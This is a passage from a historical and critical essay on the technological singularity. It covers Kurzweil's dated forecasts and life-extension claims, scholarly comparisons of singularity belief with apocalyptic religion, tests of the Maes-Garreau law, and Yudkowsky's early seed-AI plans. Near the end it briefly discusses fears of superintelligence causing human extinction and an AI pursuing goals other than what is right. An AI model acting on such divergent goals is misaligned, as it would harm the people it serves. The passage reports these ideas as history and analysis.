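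The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey made a similar argument that year in *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004). He discussed a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair said that medicine could lengthen life only modestly, perhaps by 30%. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who feared life extension, answered that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey agreed with him. The title refers to the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to your remaining life for every year you live.

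Kurzweil took the first bridge seriously. In 2009, at 61, he was swallowing 150 pills a day, having weekly infusions and selling a line of supplements. "I'm trying to stay alive," he told Kushner. "I have a plan for that." He expected to be "biologically 40" in fifteen years' time, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that this doesn't seem to have happened.

In March 2024, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, Kurzweil predicted that people who are diligent about their health would reach longevity escape velocity in 2029. After that, he said, they would gain more than a year of life expectancy each year and grow younger. He answered "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in the audience would live to 500.

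Escape velocity alone would not let people live indefinitely, because someone who stops ageing can still die of an accident or an infection. At a 1 in 100 risk of death each year, roughly what people in their early sixties face in rich countries, the chance of surviving another 500 years is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. At 1 in 1,000, closer to a young adult's risk, it is about 61%. So old people would need to become young again, and even then many would die. Kurzweil's remedy for accidents is to back up the mind on a computer, but a backup helps the person who died only if the restored copy is that person.

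### "Not yet"

Kurzweil's parents, both artists, had fled the Holocaust and wanted a less provincial religious education for their son. They sent him to a Unitarian church, where the children spent six months studying one religion and attending its services before moving on to another. After a trip to Europe, his grandfather described handling manuscripts by Leonardo da Vinci as though he had touched the work of God. Kurzweil wrote that this was the religion he grew up with, a "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas".

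Kurzweil is much less respectful of religious teaching about death. According to *Like Shattered Glass*, a hostile review from an organisation devoted to the spiritual teacher Rudolf Steiner, he calls religion "deathist rationalization". He complains that religions, having no cure for death, taught people to see it as good. This may describe some believers, but Fedorov, a devout Christian, regarded death as an evil that people had a duty to undo.

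Kurzweil uses the word "singularitarian" for someone who has understood the singularity and thought about what it means for their life. He told Kushner that being one "is a view toward life". A person can hold this view without knowing any of the formulas, and whether the formulas are right doesn't depend on anyone holding it.

In *Transcendent Man*, a 2009 documentary about him, Kurzweil is asked whether God exists. He answers "not yet", according to the Argentine news site Infobae. He thinks that evolution produces ever more knowledge, intelligence, beauty and love, and that people describe God as having these qualities without limit. He therefore sees evolution as moving towards God, and leaving biology behind as a spiritual undertaking.

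Teilhard had insisted that Omega must already exist. Kurzweil drops that premise, so he has no guarantee that the process will reach its end. On his curves, knowledge is also finite at every date, so a God with unlimited knowledge would never arrive.

### Fifty boxes

Kurzweil's father Fredric, a conductor and composer, died of heart disease in 1970, when Ray was 22. Soon after he left college, Kurzweil began looking for a way to bring his father back. He told Kushner that a person is "a mind file" that has no backup.

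Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers. He plans for an AI to send some nanobots to collect DNA from his father's grave and others into his own brain and the brains of anyone else who remembers his father. The AI would combine what the nanobots gather with the papers to produce an avatar or a robot. "I do plan to bring back my father," he says in the documentary, as quoted in The Paris Review.

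A simple version already exists. Ray Kurzweil's daughter Amy, a cartoonist, collected and digitised thousands of documents, many handwritten. Stanford Magazine describes the result as a chatbot called Fredbot that writes in Fredric's voice. NPR (2023) also reported on the project.

The full plan has the same gap as Moravec's scheme for rebuilding the dead. DNA would give roughly an identical twin of the father, with none of his memories, and the papers and other people's recollections don't include anything he thought but never expressed.

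Kurzweil partly concedes this, accepting that one can argue the re-creation would not be his father. But *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his claim that it would resemble his father more closely than Fredric himself would if he were still alive. The claim makes some sense, because a man who had lived another fifty years would have changed, but it compares the re-creation with the father his son remembers. The re-creation could meet that standard perfectly without Fredric Kurzweil ever experiencing anything again. Fedorov's duty was to the dead themselves, who gain nothing from a good likeness.

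Kushner reports that some of Kurzweil's colleagues whispered that the date of the singularity was convenient. Kurzweil was born in February 1948, so he would turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. A wish to escape death doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it does make it more important to see which parts rest on measurements.

### What changed by 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the six epochs and both of his main dates, writing that "we have kept on schedule". Several of his other figures had changed.

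| Forecast or trend | Earlier version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Computers match people | 2029 | 2029 |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| Time for computing per dollar to double | about 12 months (2005) | about 16 months |
| Nanotechnology | machines that make almost any product in the 2020s (2005) | "maturing" in the 2030s |
| Turning point for life extension | about 2024 (said in 2009) | 2029, for the diligent |

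The third row matters most for the law of accelerating returns, which requires the doubling time to shrink. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the earlier book came out. Yearly doubling over the same 18 years would have given about 260,000 times as much. The trend behind his schedule had slowed, but he kept the schedule.

Kurzweil has also become more specific about how the merger would happen. He expects that people in the 2030s will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The computers would act as extra layers of neurons and, by 2045, extend people's minds millions of times over. He expects that, within a decade of the book's publication, simple links between brains and computers will affect daily life much as smartphones do.

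He also gives more space to failure. He still expects the singularity in 2045, but now says a good outcome depends on people meeting the scientific, ethical and political challenges. If they do not, he writes, "our very survival is in question".

### Which steps does the computing curve support?

Kurzweil's promise is a chain of separate claims, and cheaper computing supports some of them much better than others.

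| Step | Kurzweil's date | What it needs besides cheap computing |
|---|---|---|
| Computers match people | 2029 | the right software |
| Medicine adds a year of life per year | 2029 | treatments that slow or reverse ageing |
| Brains connect to the cloud | 2030s | safe devices that reach enough neurons |
| The machine part of the mind outgrows the rest | by 2045 | a working connection |
| The person survives the death of the biological brain | none given | an answer to what a person is |

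The fourth step is almost pure extrapolation, because machine capacity can certainly grow faster than a brain that does not grow at all. But it depends on the third step, for which Kurzweil has no comparable curve. In 2005 he relied on the yearly doubling he saw in the resolution of brain scans, and expected scientists to understand within two decades how every region of the brain works in detail. Those two decades have passed, and according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best resolution of scans taken from outside a living human skull did not improve appreciably between 2000 and 2024.

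The neuroscientist David Linden also argues that the spaces in the brain are too small for nanobots to move through, and that Kurzweil mistakes growth in biological data, which may be exponential, for growth in understanding, which is much slower.

Kurzweil has admitted that brain-computer interfaces are developing more slowly than he predicted. He blames safety concerns, and suggests that computers may soon simulate the brain well enough for engineers to develop the interfaces without testing them on people. But as *Machines of Loving Grace* points out, he does not explain how anyone could build such a simulation without the detailed brain scans that the interfaces were supposed to provide.

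Backing up an individual mind needs still more detail. Kurzweil allowed 10^19 calculations per second for it, while a 2008 study co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the brain's computing power could be ten million times greater. If computing per dollar keeps doubling about every 1.6 years, the pace since 2000, $1,000 will buy the smaller amount around 2050 and the larger around 2090. A million dollars would buy either about 16 years sooner. So hardware might delay the backup by decades, but it wouldn't rule it out. Nobody knows which details of the brain to record, and that is the harder problem.

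Kurzweil can reply that the steps are not really separate, because machines cleverer than people would work out the biology and the engineering for us. This is his best argument, but it is weaker where the obstacle is time rather than a lack of ideas. A treatment meant to give a 70-year-old another 30 healthy years takes 30 years to test fully. Researchers could look for early signs that it works, but they would first need evidence that those signs predict a longer life. At the last step, even a perfect experiment would leave people disagreeing about whether the copy is the original person.

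### Can medicine add a year every year?

Life extension is the easiest step to check against existing records, because demographers have long measured lifespans. In adults, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age. To keep a person's risk constant as they get older, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every adult age by about 8% a year, halving it every eight years.

Escape velocity is four times faster than the best sustained record. According to *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*, the demographers Oeppen and Vaupel showed that women's life expectancy in the leading countries rose by about three months a year from 1840 to 2000. Much of that gain came from saving children, which adds many decades per life saved, and medicine cannot repeat it where hardly any children die.

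More recent gains have been smaller. *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950* (Cardona and Bishai, 2018) studied 139 countries and found that life expectancy in the healthiest group rose by 4.8 years during the 1950s but by only 2.4 years during the 2000s. The later rate is still close to Oeppen and Vaupel's three months a year. But a law of accelerating returns would lead one to expect progress in medicine to make lifespans rise faster, and the slowdown shows that it has not.

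*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* compares life expectancy by year of birth. For people born from 1900 to 1938, it rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year. For those born from 1939 to 2000, the forecast gain is 37% to 52% smaller, depending on the method. Even doubling the expected future improvements in death rates raised the gain only from 0.2 to 0.32 years, still below 0.46. In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues also found that gains were slowing, and judged radical life extension implausible in this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

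Kurzweil expects medicine to meet that condition. He forecasts a break in the trend, so a slowing trend can't refute his forecast. Other demographers warn against treating past rates as limits. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that in the 1960s many people thought the gains were nearly over, because doctors had almost eliminated deaths from infectious disease. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought large further gains. In the twentieth century, several experts calculated upper limits to human life that people later passed. Life expectancy is still rising in parts of northern Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland, and progress against cancer or dementia could bring another advance.

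This reply shows that nobody should trust a fixed ceiling. But the heart disease breakthrough came during the period Oeppen and Vaupel studied, when record life expectancy kept rising by about three months a year. Such advances sustained that pace but did not quadruple it. Kurzweil therefore needs a different kind of treatment, one that acts on ageing as a whole, and neither the computing curve nor the history of medicine is evidence that it will arrive by 2029. If he is right, death rates among his diligent followers should be falling by about 8% a year by then, which demographers could measure.

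## Is it a religion? The scholars' case and the replies

Kurzweil expects bodies that no longer age, the return of his dead father and a God who does not exist yet, and many readers have found these ideas familiar from religion. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod supplied the best-known joke about the resemblance, "the Rapture for nerds". In June 2008, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which went to more than 385,000 professionals, introduced its special issue on the singularity with an article titled *Waiting for the Rapture*. The theologian William Grassie made the comparison seriously, calling the movement "a kind of secular religion", and CTNS, an American centre for theology and science, quotes him.

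In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the American historian David Noble argued that Western inventors had for centuries pursued useful knowledge partly as a religious task. They hoped to regain the perfection that Adam lost in Eden and to prepare for the millennium, and Noble placed AI in the same tradition. His argument is strong for the seventeenth century, when people stated such hopes openly. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of science, wrote that the Fall had cost humanity its innocence and its command of nature, and that faith could partly restore the first and the arts and sciences the second. But a motive this widespread explains little about the singularity in particular, since it drove people who built working telescopes as well as people who announced the end of the world.

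Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the belief from inside the computer industry. His *One Half a Manifesto*, published online in 2000, describes a dogma he named "cybernetic totalism", which holds that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality and that people are nothing more than such patterns. Lanier liked information as a metaphor, but he thought that people who treated it as the only metaphor had moved from modest science to dogmatic religion (quoted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism*, 2008). He also thought this dogma could change human life more than any earlier religion or ideology had, because it spreads with useful machines, whose makers are mostly "true believers".

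Lanier's technical objection was that hardware kept improving while software did not, and that bad software would make near-immortality too expensive for most people. Programs that learn from data have since improved enormously, which weakens this objection, but his charge of dogma doesn't depend on it. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil accepted at least one of Lanier's six criticisms, the one aimed at people who deny that subjective experience exists or matters. So the dogma Lanier described does not match Kurzweil's views exactly.

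### Geraci's four features

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, worked out the comparison in most detail, first in a journal article, *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), and then in a 2010 book of the same title. By "Apocalyptic AI" he means the popular science books of Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others, not AI research in general. He compared these books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, including 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. He found four shared features, which Geraci and Robinson (2019) later listed in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*.

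| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good and evil struggle for the world | The mind is valuable and the body holds it back; machines are better than biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer while the wicked prosper | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades |
| A new world | God will soon set up a kingdom free of evil | Minds will live in cyberspace and then spread through the universe |
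| Purified bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People move into machine or virtual bodies and live for ever as software |

The last row is the most persuasive, because the resemblance is close and a technical forecast of cleverer machines doesn't require new bodies for human beings. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the dead would rise with spiritual bodies in place of physical ones, and Moravec's patient wakes up in a new body and leaves the old one on the operating table.

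Alienation is the weakest match. In 4 Ezra, written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, Ezra asks why God lets Israel's conquerors prosper. Moravec's complaint was that neurons are slow. If regret that life is short counts as alienation, most people are alienated, including many who expect no new world.

The word "dualism" fits only loosely, because Moravec and Kurzweil think a mind is a pattern in matter rather than an immaterial soul. But a pattern that can leave one body and continue in another does much of what a soul does, and Moravec called one essay "Dualism Through Reductionism". The greater difference is that the ancient writers divided the world into good and evil, while the modern ones divide a person into a part worth keeping and a part to replace.

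Geraci also found a shared order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and a New Jerusalem replaces it. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first creates a paradise on Earth, and then machine life takes over from biological life. Moravec describes the earthly stage as a "comfortable tribalism" in which robots do the work, which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. The ancient and modern writers both think nobody can stop these events, the ancient writers because God has planned them and the modern writers because evolution or an exponential trend drives them.

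The comparison doesn't fit every writer. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, notes that the British engineer Kevin Warwick, whom he includes in the group, expects people to add computers to their brains without leaving their bodies. The comparison fits earlier writers even less well, since Good's argument, Solomonoff's equations and the doomsday paper of 1960 include no new bodies, and von Neumann expected only instability. So Geraci's features describe Moravec's and Kurzweil's versions of the singularity much better than the ideas they inherited from earlier forecasters.

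Syed Mustafa Ali objected that Geraci had left out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson, introducing Ali's essay, called it a "powerful remonstrance". Other writers still use the comparison. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on current AI, takes its description of the old dream from Geraci.

### What Geraci found among roboticists

Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. If belief in uploading drove robotics research, he should have found it there, but many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older staff knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, and quite a few knew about uploading from science fiction.

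Geraci also surveyed robot hobbyists through websites such as robots.net, and 30% of respondents had read at least one book of the Apocalyptic AI kind. The books had therefore reached people who build robots, but the survey figure doesn't show how many readers believed them. Respondents may also read more about robots than most hobbyists do, since the survey was promoted on robotics sites. Geraci thought faith in the singularity was more common among AI researchers, but for this he relied mainly on Lanier, who joked that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the rapture in evangelical bookshops.

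Geraci himself concluded that Western robotics research "does not and cannot depend upon" these promises. Engineers can build a firefighting robot without hoping for eternal life. His case is about the public, investors and governments, who learn what robots are for from popular books. The religious reading is therefore more modest than the jokes suggest. It helps explain why some people expect intelligent machines to save them, but it offers little evidence about whether engineers can build such machines.

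### Does the resemblance count against the forecast?

The usual reply to the religious reading is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming it does the genetic fallacy. The Big Bang is a good counterexample to that assumption. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe had expanded from a tiny beginning, was a Catholic priest. Some physicists distrusted the idea because it resembled the creation story in Genesis, but later evidence supported it.

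Geraci doesn't commit the fallacy, since he says the theology deserves attention whether or not the predictions come true. In a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, he notes that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true, but that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike earlier prophets, can point to real technical achievements.

Still, learning where a belief came from can remove a reason for holding it. If you learn that a clock has stopped, the time it shows may still be right, but you can no longer rely on it. Claims about the price of computing don't have this problem, because anyone can measure it, whatever Kurzweil hopes for. But when someone promises that superhuman machines will want to bring back the dead, readers have little to go on except the author's confidence, which isn't evidence if it comes from hope.

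The philosopher Diane Proudfoot attacks promises of this second kind in her essay "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" (2012). Tipler wrote that the Omega Point "loves us" and will therefore make us immortal. Proudfoot calls this unjustified anthropomorphism, meaning that it attributes human feelings to something that may have none. Many theologians, asked how a good God could allow suffering, answer that people cannot work out God's moral attitudes. If they are right, it is hard to see how anyone could work out those of a superhuman machine.

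She also objects to the idea, which Moravec accepted, that two copies can both be the original person. Things identical to a third thing are identical to each other, so the two copies would have to be the same person, but they are two separate people. Making only one backup doesn't help, because whether a copy is me can't depend on whether somebody else made another. Moravec's view gives up the ordinary meaning of "the same person", the meaning that made the promise attractive.

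### Dates, gods and judgement

Another reply, both true and important, is that religious prophecy is vague, while Kurzweil makes dated predictions that can turn out to be wrong. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined his 1999 book with the same methods they used on the 1956 Dartmouth conference. They could do this only because his claims are about ordinary, observable events.

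But prophets give dates too. The American preacher William Miller, according to the National Humanities Center, expected Jesus to return between March 1843 and March 1844. When nothing happened, his followers moved the date to October 1844, and after that failed some of them decided that the event had taken place in heaven. Johansen and Sornette similarly reinterpreted the early slowdown in population growth. A date protects a forecaster from the charge of dogma only if he says beforehand what would count as failure and accepts the result. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for the Turing test comes close to this standard. His 2045 forecast for the singularity is further from it, because he has changed the threshold but kept the year.

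Another reply is that the singularity has no deity. This works against a narrow definition of religion, but scholars often use broader ones. The historian of religion David Chidester defines religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Geraci adopts this definition and finds that transhumanism meets it. A campaign for animal rights or much science fiction would probably meet it too, which makes the finding less interesting. Chidester also uses the term "authentic fakes" for movements that make false claims but still give people meaning and company, and Geraci applies it to Apocalyptic AI.

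The anthropologist Beth Singler is more careful with the word "fake". She studies how the public talks about faith and machines, for example in *Will AI Create A Religion?* (2024). When an audience member at a British Christian festival asked her whether AI would lead to fake religions, she questioned what they meant by "fake".

A better answer to the point about God comes from within Christianity. Zimmerman (2008) argues in *A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* that writers such as Kurzweil draw, knowingly or not, on *theosis*, the Christian teaching that human beings can become God-like. He traces it from Paul through Luther and the German philosopher Hegel. If he is right, Kurzweil's "not yet" belongs to an old tradition, although in Christianity a God already exists for people to resemble.

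The absence of a final judgement is a stronger argument against calling the singularity a religion. In Revelation the dead are judged for what they have done, and the wicked do not enter the new city. Apocalyptic AI has no equivalent, and Geraci's four features don't include one. Moravec came closest when he wrote that "antisocial software would sell poorly", which leaves morality to the market. Meridian Magazine's *Can We Become Immortal and Superintelligent by Uploading Our Brains to Supercomputers?*, written for Latter-day Saints, objects that believers hope for a change of heart along with immortality, while technological immortality requires only a purchase.

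This difference matters because judgement was much of the point of the ancient texts, which promised justice to people crushed by empires. Moravec and Kurzweil promise the reward without the justice, and Lanier's remark about cost suggests who might receive that reward. So their promise resembles apocalyptic belief in its imagery and its view of how history unfolds, but not in its morality.

### When the outcome is extinction

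Many people who now expect superhuman machines fear that the machines will kill everyone. Arc, an American magazine, reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and that his co-author Nate Soares puts them above 95%. Such a forecast offers little comfort, which counts against the claim that belief in the singularity is only a wish. It also differs from apocalyptic belief in the scholars' sense, in which some people always survive to enjoy the new world. But even Yudkowsky and Soares think a kind superintelligence might be possible one day, so some of the older hope remains.

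Singler has studied hope and despair together. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain. About 60 people came on the busier day, and most of those attending were students. One speaker said that there was a strong ethical duty to end all unpleasant experience in sentient beings. The participants looked forward to a life among the stars and treated the Earth as disposable. She compared them with members of LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking, where she found fear that machines would dominate humanity. According to Geraci and Robinson, Singler argues that anxiety is the root of both attitudes. This seems plausible, since people content with their lives rarely dream of replacing their bodies. But if both attitudes come from anxiety, it can't explain why the two groups differ.

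James Hughes, a sociologist who was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, made the comparison from inside the movement. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) starts from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1987 proposal that people's cultural leanings, such as egalitarianism or individualism, shape which technological risks they fear. Researchers had tested this mostly on modest dangers, such as handguns and genetically modified food. Hughes thought that threats to the whole species bring out deeper millennial habits of mind, which lead people to exaggerate or underrate the danger and sometimes to become fatalistic about it.

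American Protestants show the difference clearly. In the early nineteenth century many postmillennialists believed that Christ was already defeating evil and would return after a long period of improvement, so they campaigned against slavery and alcohol and for better schools and prisons. Premillennialists like Miller expected Christ to come first, into a world that people could not perfect. Believers in Kurzweil's smooth curves risk the postmillennialists' mistake of treating every disaster as a temporary setback, while people certain of doom risk the premillennialists' mistake of giving up on reform.

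Hughes wanted to remove these habits and then assess the risks on their merits. This approach suits him as a transhumanist because it lets him keep his forecasts. But it is also the most useful version of the comparison, because it gives people a list of errors to check for in themselves instead of a label.

### Why did forecast and hope join?

Noble and Geraci favour Christian inheritance as the explanation. Even a lifelong atheist who grows up in America or Europe knows the story of heaven and may retell it without noticing. Geraci tested this by looking at Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism have shaped ideas about robots. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals to welcome them. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture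 that some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the buddha-nature", although he said nobody could be sure that a robot would ever be conscious.

In these examples robots join the existing world, and nobody needs to escape from it. But the examples come from one country, Geraci himself asks for far more data, and he doesn't measure how many Japanese readers hope to upload their minds. The wish for immortality doesn't depend on Christianity, since Chinese emperors took elixirs to obtain it. Inheritance from Christianity explains why, in writing about the singularity, the wish comes with an imminent date, a transformed world and new bodies for everyone.

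Proudfoot considers whether fear of death explains belief in the singularity. She refers to terror management theory, in which psychologists propose that people who know they must die cling to beliefs that offer some kind of survival. The anthropologist Ernest Becker had made a similar argument about human culture, and in *Welcome To the Machine*, Bornschein (2011) recognised Becker's theme in the *Time* cover story "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The fear plainly moved Ettinger, and Kurzweil says he is trying to stay alive. It explains much less about Good or Solomonoff, who promised individuals nothing, or about Vinge, who doubted that a very long life would be worth living. Proudfoot adds that this explanation doesn't show the singularity forecast to be false, any more than it shows a traditional religion to be false.

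Science fiction gave these writers much of their material. Ettinger found the idea of cryonics in a magazine story, Vinge encountered the singularity as a problem for novelists, and Moravec first published on uploading in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine, in 1978. Ettinger hoped that poets and novelists would "create a more active demand" for his ideas.

Novelists spread the ideas, but without the reassurance. In Charles Stross's fiction, machines after the singularity use uploaded human minds as money, and Cory Doctorow built a murder mystery around uploading. In an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Doctorow wrote that his singularity stories have the same relation to futurism "as romance novels do to love". So science fiction explains how the ideas spread, especially to the graduate students Geraci met. But its readers found warnings as well as promises, so it doesn't explain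 why some of them treated the promises as a plan.

There is some evidence of the search for money and followers too. Kurzweil testified to the US Congress in favour of a nanotechnology law that passed in December 2003. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with leading Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but he doesn't separate Kurzweil's influence from that of other people who wanted the money. In 2007 a report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity and cited Kurzweil. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found at a NASA site in California with money from Google, received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

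However, some of the people who controlled the money were believers. William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which aims to preserve people's minds by uploading them. Nobody had to deceive him with promises of immortality. Money and publicity probably explain why the hopeful version spread further than the others, but not why people first believed it.

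### Do forecasters date the event to save themselves?

The explanation from fear of death can be tested, because forecasters who want the singularity to rescue them should date it just before they expect to die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the journalist Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that Maes listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading, compared each date with the year that person would turn 70, and found that they matched. But the story reached Kelly through the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

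Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law properly in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines as capable as people. For 55 of these, the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated. Armstrong and Sotala subtracted the expected date of death from the predicted date of AI, so a forecaster who fit the law exactly would score zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, scored within five years of zero.

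That is about what chance would produce. If the scores were spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, a ten-year window in the middle would hold about 17% of them.

A looser version of the law holds only that forecasters want to be alive for the singularity. Kelly's own small search found that many people expect it within their lifetime, but this is weak evidence of such a wish, because a 45-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years will usually live to see it whatever his motive. Age is a better test. Under the law, older forecasters should give much nearer dates, since a 30-year-old could predict a date 50 years away and still expect to see it, while a 70-year-old could look only about ten years ahead. AI Impacts checked a later version of the same data and found a correlation of −0.017 between age and the predicted wait, which means that age accounts for about 0.03% of the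 variation.

Armstrong and Sotala did make a mistake in the same paper, reporting that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed with her. Their negative result on the law still looks sound, because the error was in the comparison between experts and others, and the age correlation tests the law by a different method.

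It applies to human-level AI, however, which wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts suggests that the law might hold for uploading or the singularity, where the forecaster's own life is at stake. The best-known dated forecasts in the idea's history provide a small test of this suggestion.

| Forecaster | Born | Forecast made | Date given | Age in that year | Personal escape from death? |
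|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1838 | 1909 | 1921 | 83 | no |
| Von Foerster | 1911 | 1960 | 2026 | 115 | no |
| Good | 1916 | 1962 | 1978 | 62 | no |
| Solomonoff | 1926 | 1985 | 2036 | 110 | no |
| Moravec | 1948 | 1989 | 2029 | 81 | yes |
| Vinge | 1944 | 1993 | 2030 at the latest | 86 | possibly |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2005 | 2045 | 97 | yes |

The forecasters who offered no escape chose dates when they would be anywhere from 62 to 115 years old, and two of them put the event well after their own likely deaths. The three who held out some hope of escape chose dates when they would be between 81 and 97, ages a healthy optimist might expect to reach. This is what AI Impacts would lead one to expect, but it is weak evidence. Moravec and Kurzweil hardly count as two separate cases, because they were born in the same year and extended the same trend in computer prices. Anyone born in 1948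 who did the same arithmetic would have got a date within their likely lifetime, whether or not they wished for one.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another pattern, in which people predict that human-level AI is about 20 years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by others. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Predicting a wait of about 20 years makes a researcher's work seem important now and leaves little chance of embarrassment before retirement, so the pattern fits the search for funds and followers better than the fear of death. People may also just say 20 years when they mean that something is far off but possible.

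The direct test of whether the wish to be rescued influences forecasts would use predictions of uploading, as Maes did. Her data are gone, so someone would have to collect the predictions again. Many of the people who made them are now old enough to show whether they move their predicted dates as they age.

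## From hope to hazard, 2000 to 2014

Critics who called the singularity a religion were mostly attacking people who looked forward to it, but some of its keenest supporters had already come to fear it. The clearest case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 wanted to see a self-improving machine within ten years. By late 2002 he had concluded that his earlier design would have wiped out the human race.

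### Why hurry?

Yudkowsky found the idea as a teenager, in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In a later message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled reading Vinge's sentence about a point where the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He thought Vinge was right and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in a message headed *Sites* (1996). The essay argued that nobody could usefully discuss life after the singularity. Its "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the singularity "as fast as possible".

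Yudkowsky had an argument for rushing towards a singularity that nobody could describe, which he reconstructed in a 2008 essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility can't affect any decision. Suppose that, if life does have meaning, building a superintelligence is worth 5 and not building it is worth 3. Someone who gives life a 10% chance of having meaning compares 0.5 with 0.3, and someone who gives it a 90% chance compares 4.5 with 2.7, so both would build it.

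Yudkowsky thought building the machine was worth more than further argument, because people had argued about meaning for 2,500 years without settling it and finding the answer would take a better mind. When critics objected that the machine might kill everyone, he replied that they must mean either that extinction is right or that nothing is. If nothing is right, he argued, they had no grounds for objecting.

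The arithmetic is correct, but the reply to the critic depends on the assumption that any mind that worked out what was right would necessarily do it. Yudkowsky later said he had never noticed this assumption. A machine could understand exactly what people mean by "right" and still pursue something else, if its designers gave it a different goal.

### Racing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had also grown up believing that people who wanted to restrain technology were the successors of those who had opposed vaccines and anaesthetics. In *Raised in Technophilia* he dates his first doubts about this to 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. Other enthusiasts claimed that defending against it would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and realised for the first time that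 humanity might not survive.

Yudkowsky still concluded that AI had to come quickly, but now the reason was that it had to arrive before nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) he set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself. These were deadlines for beating nanotechnology, and he said explicitly that they were not the most likely dates.

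Parts of the plan were practical. Volunteers would write the core program openly, as they had written the Linux operating system, and companies would pay for AI that helped programmers find mistakes and write software more cheaply. A non-profit Singularity Institute would raise money, ideally from Silicon Valley millionaires. If governments tried to regulate the work, supporters were to oppose or evade the rules, and the project might move to Australia or China. Yudkowsky and his backers created the Institute in July 2000, and he soon replaced the open project with a small private research team.

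### The Singularitarian Principles

According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian". It had meant a person who advocates the idea that a singularity will come. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) narrowed it to someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. Kurzweil's later definition does not require that work.

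Yudkowsky wanted to keep religion out of the singularity. He held that it had to be "natural, non-mystical" and caused by technology, and that anyone who hoped to bring on Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist" instead. He denied that the principles were articles of faith. When a correspondent joked in September 2000 that believers should be called "Eliezerarians", he replied that "This is not a cult" and that he had no authority over anyone (Yudkowsky, 2000, in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*).

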